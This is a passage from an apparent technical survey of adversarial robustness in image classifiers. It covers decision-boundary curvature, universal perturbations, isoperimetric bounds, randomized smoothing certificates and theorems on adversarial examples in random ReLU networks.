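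They also measured how much of a perturbation's length lies in the subspace of these 200 directions. The fraction is 0.25 for random noise, as expected from $\sqrt{200/3072}$. It is 0.64 with LeNet and 0.60 with NiN for the shortest perturbations, but only about 0.1 for the difference between two images. If the boundary were flat near each image, an attacker restricted to this subspace would need perturbations about 1.6 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 3.9 times in a random subspace of the same size.

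There is a geometric reason to expect this overlap. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, and moving along a direction in which the boundary curves tilts the perpendicular toward or away from that direction. The shortest perturbations for different images should therefore differ mainly along the curved directions.

A boundary that looks flat near an image can still bend over longer distances. With a linear classifier, any average of several images from one predicted class also belongs to that class. Fawzi and colleagues tested random averages with three ImageNet networks. An average of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, and averages of more images did so much less often. They also looked for paths between 1,000 pairs of images with the same predicted label and always found one that appeared to stay in the class and deviated only slightly from a straight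 line. (They checked closely spaced points along each path, which is not a proof.)

The most recent measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They studied ResNets, a convolutional design from 2016, mainly on CIFAR-10, so their results may not carry over to transformers or to larger images. For each of 100 images, they searched for the shortest successful perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 directions. The required length grew slowly, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes were still hard to see at the 50th direction.

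This result limits how flat the boundary can be. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the first perturbation would be perpendicular to it, and any direction perpendicular to that perturbation would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. A linear classifier with ten classes allows at most nine mutually perpendicular perturbations of this kind, because the perpendiculars to its boundaries span only nine dimensions. Fifty short ones are possible only because the boundary bends around the image. Still, 50 directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available, so random noise rarely has a large component along them.

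Between these directions, the boundary also stayed close to the image in most cases. The evidence for this is less complete because Paiton and colleagues kept only boundary points with valid pixel values. For the ordinary network, this excluded up to 60% of the random directions they sampled.

Their curvature measurements, at boundary points near 50 images, agree with the earlier pattern. Every point has both positive and negative curvature, ordinarily trained networks tend toward negative curvature, and the curvature is much larger in the subspaces found by the attack than in random ones. They claim that their method corrects errors in previous curvature estimates, and list *Robustness of classifiers* among the works it improves on. The older studies therefore seem more reliable for the pattern than for exact values.

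After adversarial training, the boundary was both farther from the images and flatter. Paiton and colleagues present this as new support for a claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi, Uesato and Frossard in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019). The training method affected the curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy did. In random subspaces, the difference between the two kinds of training was smaller, as expected if adversarial training mainly flattens the few curved directions.

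A flatter boundary brings the gap between random and worst-case robustness closer to its value for linear classifiers. It does not by itself make the classifier robust, since some linear classifiers are fragile.

### One perturbation that fools many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that alters the classifier's answer for most images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) traces it to two properties that images can share. For simplicity, the paper assumes every image has the same worst-case distance $\Delta$.

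The first property is that the directions perpendicular to the boundary are shared across images. Suppose the boundary is flat near each image and the shortest perturbations for all images lie in one subspace of dimension $m$. A random vector in this subspace acts like random noise in $m$ dimensions, so a vector of length of order $\sqrt{m}\,\Delta$ crosses the boundary for most images if we may either add or subtract it. We need both options because a fixed vector moves some images toward their boundary and others away from it. Since random vectors succeed on most images on average, at least one vector must succeed on most images.

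For a linear classifier with ten classes, $m$ is 9. Fooling 80% of images, with either sign, takes a vector about 11 times as long as the worst-case distance, though the theorem's constants guarantee this only at 25 times. Random noise in all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would have to be about 220 times the worst-case distance. But for deep networks, the shared subspace usually has many more dimensions than there are classes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find that this explanation predicts longer universal perturbations than are needed to fool the networks.

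The second property is shared positive curvature. The boundary curves around the input like a sphere, so a perturbation parallel to the nearest part of the boundary eventually crosses it, whether added or subtracted. If the boundaries near most images curve around them with radius $R$ along most directions in a common $m$-dimensional subspace, a random vector in that subspace changes the classifier's labels for most images at a length of order $\sqrt{R\Delta} + R/\sqrt{m}$. More curvature means a smaller $R$ and a shorter universal perturbation.

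Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet with CIFAR-10. From 100 training images, they calculated the directions with the largest average positive curvature, and found that the boundary also curved around new images along most of them. They then drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions, each a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. These vectors fooled nearly 85% of the new images, about as many as vectors found by an earlier search algorithm that needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations fooled fewer.

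Almost any vector in the curved subspace works as a universal perturbation, so a network can have many that look nothing alike. This would explain why training on a few of them helped little in earlier experiments. Different networks also share some of the curved directions. Along a direction computed from CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, the boundary of VGG-16 also curved around most of the images shown. This helps to explain why a universal perturbation made for one network often fools another.

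## What errors under random noise imply about the nearest error, for any classifier

For a flat boundary, the share of noisy copies of an image that a classifier gets wrong determines the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. This relation can fail for curved boundaries, but a weaker version holds for every classifier if we measure the distance from the noisy copies instead of the clean image.

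### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Among all regions of the plane with a given area, a disc has the shortest perimeter. It also gains the least area when we add every point within a distance $t$ of it. Such results are called isoperimetric inequalities. In the Gaussian version, probability under a normal distribution replaces area, and the region that grows least is a half-space.

In symbols, let $X$ be a random point whose coordinates vary independently around those of $x$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $E$ be any set that $X$ hits with probability $\mu$. Then

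$$\Pr[X \text{ lies within } t \text{ of } E] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a half-space the two sides are equal, because its edge is $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from $x$ and adding all points within $t$ of it moves the edge closer to $x$ by $t$.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this to images. The point $x$ is now a correctly classified image, $X$ is a noisy copy, and $E$ contains all the inputs that the classifier mislabels. Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes the true class, so $\mu$ is the classifier's error rate on noisy copies. If $\mu$ is below ½, the right side of the inequality reaches ½ at

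$$t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

so at least half of the noisy copies lie within this distance of an error.

For an ImageNet photograph with $n = 150{,}528$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about $0.1 \times 388 \approx 39$. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, which is 0.6% of the length of the noise. As with linear classifiers, the dimension affects the length of the noise but not the 0.23.

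Making fewer errors increases this distance slowly. An error rate of one in a million raises the limit only to 0.48. Even for very strong noise with $\sigma = 0.6$, Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ before the distance could exceed 5. (The exact threshold is about $4 \times 10^{-17}$.)

### Measurements on five networks

Ford and colleagues compared the limit with measurements on three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. Some were trained normally, some on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. For each test image, they drew 1,000 noisy copies, used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error to each copy, and took the median distance.

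For all five networks, the median distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit. The true medians may be somewhat lower, since the search does not always find the nearest error. Adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing errors in noise. Once the distances are near the limit, they can't increase much further unless errors in noise decrease.

They also measured the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, for which the inequality gives no guarantee. If the boundary were flat, this distance would be $2.33\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level that causes errors 1% of the time. Most images were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

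Single images can deviate much more from the flat-boundary prediction. Noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made an ImageNet network misclassify a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of trials. If the boundary were flat, it would be 0.246 away. An attack aimed at the poodle class succeeded at a distance of 0.189, and one that accepted any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack found an error at 0.159, while the printed prediction was 0.081. That prediction appears to be a mistake, since the printed error rate of 0.21% gives 0.115, and 0.081 would require a rate of 2.1%.

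Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as a network's errors in noise would lead one to expect, so strange properties of the boundary aren't needed to explain the distance. This doesn't explain why networks make those errors, and training on noise doesn't eliminate them. A CIFAR-10 network trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. When training and testing both used $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand under noise. For each of these images, half of the noisy copies are within 0.31 of an error.

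### Why the theorem does not cover the clean image

Suppose the classifier is right inside a ball centered at the clean image and wrong outside it. In high dimensions, nearly all noise has almost the same length. For the ImageNet example, the length averages 38.80 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a ball of radius 38.96 contains 99% of the noisy copies. The clean image is then 38.96 from the nearest error, which is 167 times as far as for a flat boundary with the same error rate. The median noisy copy, however, is 0.16 from an error.

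The table compares this ball with other error regions. In each case the error rate is 1%, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $n = 150{,}528$.

| Region where the classifier errs | Distance from the median noisy copy | Distance from the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| A half-space | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Two half-spaces on opposite sides, 0.5% each | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Everything outside a ball around the clean image | 0.16 | 38.96 |
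| A half-space and a tiny pocket beside the clean image | 0.23 | almost 0 |

The half-space gives the largest distance in the middle column, as the theorem requires. For the clean image, the ball is the extreme case, so the error rate guarantees only an error within roughly the length of the noise. It sets no lower limit on the distance to the nearest error, because random noise almost never hits a tiny pocket of errors. Ford and colleagues' measurements on clean images therefore do not follow from the theorem, but they are evidence that the boundaries near those images are roughly flat, which agrees with the curvature studies.

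Ford and colleagues examined a digit classifier that adversarial training had made more robust to small changes to each pixel of a clean digit, but less accurate in random noise. The network reportedly gains its robustness by rounding pixels to black or white, much as Schmidt and colleagues described. In Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

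Ford and colleagues still recommend testing defenses in noise. Several published defenses had only made errors harder for standard attacks to find, and none of those they tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing in noise also takes much less computation than searching for the nearest error. Given the digit network, a poor result is a reason to suspect a defense but does not prove that it fails.

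### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Accuracy in noise can also guarantee robustness, but for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier and build a smoothed one. To classify $x$, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise many times, asks the base classifier for a label each time, and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier gives the winning label with probability $p > ½$. Then no perturbation shorter than

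$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With more classes, the guarantee is $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$, where $q$ is the probability of the runner-up.

For the proof, fix a perturbation $\delta$. It moves the center of the noise from $x$ to $x + \delta$. Among all base classifiers that give the winning label with probability $p$ around $x$, we look for the one that gives it least often around $x + \delta$. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, this is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its probability of giving the winning label falls to

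$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above ½ as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than $R$. The half-space is again the extreme case, and it also proves that the guarantee cannot be improved. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same $p$ leads to a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves it unchanged and $R$ is exactly its worst-case distance.

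With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.23, which is also the upper limit found earlier on the median distance from noisy copies to an error of the base classifier. Here it is a lower limit on the distance from the clean image to a change in the smoothed classifier's answer. The base classifier can still make errors in a tiny region beside the clean image, because such a region has almost no effect on the vote. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the base classifier. For the smoothed classifier, it ensures a correct answer only if the vote on the clean image is correct.

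Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one shown.

| Radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Typical noise length | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 97 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 37% | 57% |
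| 2.0 | 0.50 | 194 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 388 | 12% | 44% |

In most of these cases, the noise is more than a hundred times as long as the perturbations it protects against. A perturbation of length 1 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. Stronger noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy because it hides more of the image.

The probability $p$ has to be estimated from samples, which limits the radius that can be certified. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius is too large. Even if the base classifier gives every copy the same label, this many samples can certify a radius of at most $3.8\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the limit is 0.95, so a radius of 1 requires stronger noise. Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples,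 but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of the images.

The formula contains no $n$, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the certified radius can still grow with image size, because larger images tolerate stronger noise. A photograph with 224 by 224 pixels can take about four times as much noise as its 56 by 56 version, because averaging reduces the noise as it did with copied pixels. Its certified radius grows by the same factor.

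The base classifier must also learn to recognize noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier results for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5, with other kinds of noise. The methods certified 56% to 70% of the test images after training on noisy images, but only 10% to 13% after ordinary training, hardly more than the 10% expected from guessing.

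Work published in 2026 still treats the amount of computation as the main obstacle to smoothing. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that smoothing requires thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, and regards even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate as unacceptable for security-critical uses. It instead builds networks with a strict limit on how fast their outputs can change, which gives certificates without random sampling, and scales them to a billion parameters. It also notes that diffusion models, which remove the noise before classification, have improved the results of smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* keeps the noise but calculates its effect with a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times faster certification. The original smoothing guarantee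 has the advantage of assuming nothing about the base network.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

The isoperimetric argument can also apply to clean images if they are spread out like Gaussian noise. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in 3072 dimensions and a classifier misclassifies 1% of inputs. By the isoperimetric inequality, 99% of inputs are then within a distance of 4.65 of an error. A typical input has length 55, so this distance is only about 8% of its length. Three papers from 2018 proved results of this kind for broader families of data. Their results hold for every classifier, or nearly every one, but each requires an assumption about the data.

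*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) assumes that the data distribution is concentrated, meaning that nearly all inputs lie close to any set containing at least half of the probability. Any classifier with a non-negligible error rate is then vulnerable. The proof uses the assumption twice. Suppose the errors make up 1% of the data, and let $A$ contain all inputs within a distance $b$ of an error. If $A$ had less than half of the probability, the inputs outside $A$ would have more than half, so nearly all inputs, including some errors, would lie within $b$ of them. This is impossible because every input outside $A$ is farther than $b$ from every error. So $A$ has at least half of the probability, and by the same assumption nearly all inputs lie within $b$ of $A$, and therefore within $2b$ of an error.

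Many standard distributions satisfy the assumption. For example, if an input has $n$ independent parts, changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them is enough to cause an error on most inputs. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can find such changes in polynomial time. However, pixels in natural images are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated.

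Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes $d$ independent standard normal numbers, the latent variables, and turns them into an image. Moving the latent variables by a distance $s$ changes the image by at most $Ls$, for some constant $L$. If no class has more than half of the probability, a perturbation of length $\eta$ can change the classifier's answer for a share of images of at least

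$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. If the generator preserves typical lengths, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation is small relative to the image when $L$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. This comparison depends on the dimension of the latent space, not the number of pixels.

They estimated the limit with generators that had 100 latent variables. For SVHN, the limit implies that a quarter of the images have a successful perturbation no longer than 36% of the typical image length. For CIFAR-10, the figure is 10%. The measured values for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were about 0.02%, and adversarial training raised this to 0.2%. The CIFAR-10 limit is 50 times the perturbation that fooled the most robust network they tested, so it can't explain why that network was so fragile. Most of the looseness seems to come from the estimate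 of the generator's smoothness. In the latent space, where smoothness plays no role, the limit for SVHN was less than three times the networks' robustness.

Shafahi and colleagues replace the generator with a limit on density. Suppose that images fill the cube of pixel values from 0 to 1, and that the density of a class is nowhere more than $U$ times that of the uniform distribution. If the classifier assigns this class to at most half of the cube, then a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance $\eta$, with probability at least

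$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\eta^2}}{2\pi\eta}.$$

With $U = 2$, this is above 99.9% at $\eta = 1$, a small distance compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55. But $U$ can be very large. If every pixel of a digit class stayed within half of its range, $U$ would be at least $2^{784}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing for perturbations shorter than about 9.3, even though digits of different classes can be as close as 3.03 to each other. If the images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to spread such data out, which makes $U$ finite but not necessarily small. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

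The three results also differ in what counts as an adversarial example. Mahloujifar and colleagues count only real mistakes, so their theorem does not apply to a classifier without errors. The other two papers cover perfect classifiers as well, but their definitions include perturbations that really change the class of the image. If the permitted perturbation is large enough to do that, the vulnerability is not a defect of the classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise distinguishes its own bounds, which apply even when there are no ordinary test errors, from results that start from such errors.

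### Whether real images satisfy the assumptions

People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so human vision seems to be a robust classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision tolerates large perturbations, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove a general version of this reply in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If a classifier has at most a share $\delta$ of errors under attacks of length $\eta$, then for at least one class, a share $1 - \delta$ of the images lies in a region whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-n\eta}$. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is almost the opposite of what Mahloujifar and colleagues mean by the word.) This is because robust images must lie deep inside the region assigned to their class, and high-dimensional regions have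 very little volume away from their edges. For example, shrinking the radius of a 3072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of its volume.

A small volume is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own region and the regions are far enough apart. In their example, the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. One class stays within 0.1 of a fixed point $P$, where its density rises to infinity, and the other is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing here because the density has no upper limit, and a linear classifier is robust. In high dimensions, such as $n = 3072$, nearly all of the second class is about 1.57 from $P$, so a boundary at distance 0.8 withstands changes of up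 to 0.7 for almost every input.

The example proves that the limits can be avoided, but not that this happens with photographs. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) therefore tried to measure concentration from samples of real images. It searched regions containing a fixed share of the images for one that gains as few new images as possible when expanded by the permitted perturbation. If that region gains few images, concentration alone does not guarantee that a classifier is vulnerable, because the classifier's errors could in principle occupy it.

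Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by restricting it to half-spaces. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value, they found regions that leave more than 93% of images out of the attacker's reach, compared with about 82% for the earlier method. Apart from sampling error, a better search could only raise this figure, so concentration can explain the vulnerability of at most about 7% of images, a far smaller share than is vulnerable in adversarially trained networks.

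Their theory for Gaussian data suggests why half-spaces can grow so slowly. If the data vary much more in some directions than in others, the slowest-growing region under Euclidean attacks is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation. If the standard deviation in this direction is 10, moving the boundary outward by 0.5 increases the half-space's share of the data from 1% to only 1.14%. With a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the share would rise to 3.4%.

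These estimates do not use the labels, though. The regions need not resemble the errors of any trainable classifier. Prescott and colleagues do not construct a classifier that reaches 93%. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) agrees that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers, but argues that a realistic limit on robustness must take the labels into account.

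## Neural networks with random weights

When a neural network has random weights, as it does at the start of training, almost any input $x$ provably has a perturbation of length about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ that changes the answer. The randomness lies in the weights, so the theorems assume almost nothing about the data, unlike the isoperimetric results for arbitrary classifiers. In most of these results, an attacker can provably find the perturbation by following the gradient.

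### A random linear classifier

For a fixed input $x$ and a classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with $w$ in a uniformly random direction, the worst-case distance to the boundary is $|w \cdot x|/\|w\|_2 = \|x\|_2|u_1|$, where $u_1$ is the component of a random unit vector along $x$. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for random noise, except that the weights are random instead of the perturbation. The typical size of $u_1$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the boundary typically lies $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ away. For $n = 3072$, this is 1.8% of the input's length. Only about 8% of random classifiers have their boundary within a tenth of this typical distance.

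Random noise has to be far longer than a worst-case perturbation to change a classifier's answer. Noise as long as the input is almost perpendicular to it, so adding it turns the input by about 45 degrees. A random flat boundary through the origin separates two inputs with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The noise therefore changes the answers of 25% of random classifiers. Noise a tenth as long turns the input by 5.7 degrees and changes the answers of 3%.

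### Why random networks are nearly linear around an input

A network with one hidden layer of $k$ neurons computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\psi(w_i \cdot x).$$

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input and applies the activation $\psi$, a fixed nonlinear function. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\psi(t) = \max(0, t)$, which replaces negative sums with zero. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) draw every entry of $w_i$ from a normal distribution with variance $1/n$ and set each $a_i$ to $\pm 1$ by a coin toss. Their inputs have length $\sqrt{n}$, so each $w_i \cdot x$ is a standard normal number. Since $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ equals 1, they need to show that a step of constant length changes the answer.

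The output is a sum of $k$ terms with random signs, divided by $\sqrt{k}$. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum is of order $\sqrt{k}$ and the output is of order 1, however wide the network is. For ReLU, the output's standard deviation is 0.71.

The gradient is also of order 1. It equals $\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_i a_i\,\psi'(w_i \cdot x)\,w_i$, and its squared length is close to the average of $\psi'(w_i \cdot x)^2$. A ReLU has slope 1 when its neuron is active and 0 otherwise. About half the neurons are active, so the gradient's length is about $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. If the gradient stayed the same, a step of length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, typically about 1, would bring the output to zero.

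The gradient stays nearly the same over such a step. With ReLU, it changes only when neurons switch on or off. A fixed perturbation of length 1 changes $w_i \cdot x$ by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is rarely enough to change its sign. For $n = 3072$, about 0.6% of the neurons switch, and the gradient changes by about 11% of its length.

These properties combine as follows. Suppose that $|f(x)|$ is at most $a$, that the gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$, and that it changes by at most $C/3$ anywhere within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$. If $f(x)$ is positive, a step of length $2a/C$ against the gradient lowers the output by at least

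$$\frac{2a}{C}\left(C - \frac{C}{3}\right) = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than enough to change its sign.

ReLU networks without biases (constants added to the weighted sums) resemble random linear classifiers even more closely. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) use the fact that $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$ for such networks of any depth, and show that the gradient at a fixed input points in a uniformly random direction. The linear approximation at $x$ is therefore a random linear classifier, and its boundary lies at the distance calculated above.

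To prove that an attack by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, succeeds, it is enough to show that the gradient stays large along the path, because the flow adjusts its direction as it moves. For a single-step attack, the proof must also show that the gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout the step. A proof by isoperimetry doesn't use the gradient, but it also doesn't give the attacker a direction to follow.

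### Fully connected networks

In a fully connected network, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these theorems. It covers ReLU networks of constant depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input $x$, gradient flow changes the network's answer with high probability within a distance of order $\sqrt{\ln n}\,\|x\|_2/\sqrt{n}$. Gradient descent with small enough steps does the same.

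Daniely and Schacham use a property they call surjectivity to prove that the gradient stays long. A weight matrix is surjective in this sense if it maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some constant radius. ReLU complicates the proof, because an inactive neuron in effect deletes a column of the next layer's matrix. They show that a random matrix with many more columns than rows stays surjective even when only a constant fraction of its columns remains. Moving the input by about $\sqrt{\ln n}$ switches off too few neurons to destroy surjectivity. The gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length stays above a constant. The argument fails if a layer is wider than the previous one, since a matrix cannot map a space onto one with more dimensions.

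Bubeck and colleagues removed the requirement that layers narrow for networks with one hidden layer. For activations with a smooth derivative, the number of neurons $k$ can range from a constant to nearly exponential in $n$. For ReLU, it must be at least of order $n\ln^2 n$ and at most about $e^{n^{0.24}}$. A single gradient step is enough, and if the attack may fail with probability $\gamma$, its length is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)}$, without the earlier factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

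The limits on width come from the method of proof. The gradient step depends on the weights, so a bound for one fixed perturbation isn't enough. Bubeck and colleagues cover the ball of possible perturbations with a grid, prove the bound at every grid point and extend it to the points in between. Wider networks require a finer grid, and an exponentially wide network would require too many grid points. With ReLU, up to $4n$ neurons may switch on or off between neighboring grid points. Their combined effect is small only if they are a small share of all the neurons, which explains the lower limit on $k$.

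For ReLU, they also note that the direction $\sum_i a_iw_i$ works in place of the gradient for every input, so the network has a universal perturbation direction. This is because each neuron's slope is either 0 or 1, which is ½ plus or minus ½, and the first ½ doesn't depend on the input. The output changes at a rate of about 0.5 along this direction, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the universal perturbation needs to be about 1.4 times as long. The attacker still has to choose whether to add or subtract it.

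Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks and tested 100 inputs on each. The average step size needed to change the answer was roughly constant as $n$ and $k$ grew. With one hidden layer and both $n$ and $k$ above 50, the gradient step changed every answer. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly but had to be larger before every attack succeeded. The success rate is weaker evidence than the constant step size, because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient. With ReLU, the longest allowed step has a length of about 14, twice that of a 50-dimensional input.

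Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any constant depth. They require the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, to be at least some power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Width can therefore vary from layer to layer, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. Their proof uses a separate grid after each bottleneck, a layer narrower than all those before it, because the possible perturbations fill fewer dimensions there.

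However, the proof for a single hidden layer assumes that $n$ and $k$ both exceed $(C\ln d_{\max})^{240}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the larger of the two and $C$ is an unspecified constant. Even with $C = 1$, the network would need more than $10^{780}$ input pixels and as many neurons. The experiments suggest that ordinary sizes are enough, but the theorem does not cover them.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Until then, exponentially wide networks might have been more robust. They allow almost any continuous activation whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial. The depth is again constant, the widths must tend to infinity with $n$, and a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. Their theorem also covers Gaussian processes, the random functions that infinitely wide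 networks become.

They avoid the grid by proving approximate linearity only along the gradient. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. But the slopes of the first-layer neurons depend only on the numbers $w_i \cdot x$, which are independent of the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to $x$. One can therefore fix these numbers and redraw the perpendicular parts, which shows that the gradient is almost entirely a random vector perpendicular to $x$. Montanari and Wu repeat the argument to find the distribution of the output after the step.

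Activations other than ReLU can make the result depend on the scale of the input. If $\psi(t) = \max(0, t-1)$ and the input is much shorter than $\sqrt{n}$, no neuron reaches the threshold of 1. The output is then zero, and small perturbations do not change it. Montanari and Wu therefore assume that the input's length is of order $\sqrt{n}$.

Their general theorem states only that the success probability approaches 1. For networks with one hidden layer and an activation of limited slope, they also give an explicit failure probability, which includes a term of order $n^{-1/4} + k^{-1/4}$. This term shrinks so slowly that, even if its unspecified constant is 1 and the network is an infinitely wide ReLU network, the theorem guarantees a failure rate below 1% only for inputs with more than 1.6 billion dimensions.

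### What great depth changes

All these results for fully connected networks assume a constant depth, and some limit is necessary. A wide ReLU layer with random weights makes different inputs more alike. If two inputs have an angle $\theta$ between them, the angle $\theta'$ between the layer's outputs satisfies, on average,

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Perpendicular inputs are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 degrees after two and 29 degrees after ten. In a deep enough network, the angle is nearly zero and every input produces nearly the same output.

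Bartlett and colleagues prove this for networks with at least $n^3$ layers of suitable width. With probability at least 90%, the output varies by at most a fraction of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ over all inputs of length 1. The network then gives all these inputs the same label, so none of them has an adversarial example. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the theorem requires at least 29 billion layers, so it has little bearing on networks in use.

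Montanari and Wu point out that this example depends on the network being unbalanced. If a network assigns each label to a substantial share of the inputs on a sphere, isoperimetry guarantees that most of those inputs have adversarial examples, whatever the network's depth. Whether a single gradient step can find them is an open question. It might fail because the output becomes a rougher function of the input as depth increases.

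The formula for $\theta'$ also gives the effect of random noise, which these theorems don't cover. Adding noise of the same length as the input rotates the input by 45 degrees, and one wide ReLU layer reduces this angle to 41 degrees. The final layer is a random linear classifier of the hidden layer's output, so the noise changes the answer in 41/180, or 23%, of networks, compared with 25% of random linear classifiers. The gap is therefore of order √n for these networks as well.

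### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of an image. Its full weight matrix contains many repeated entries and zeros, so proofs that assume independent weights do not apply directly.

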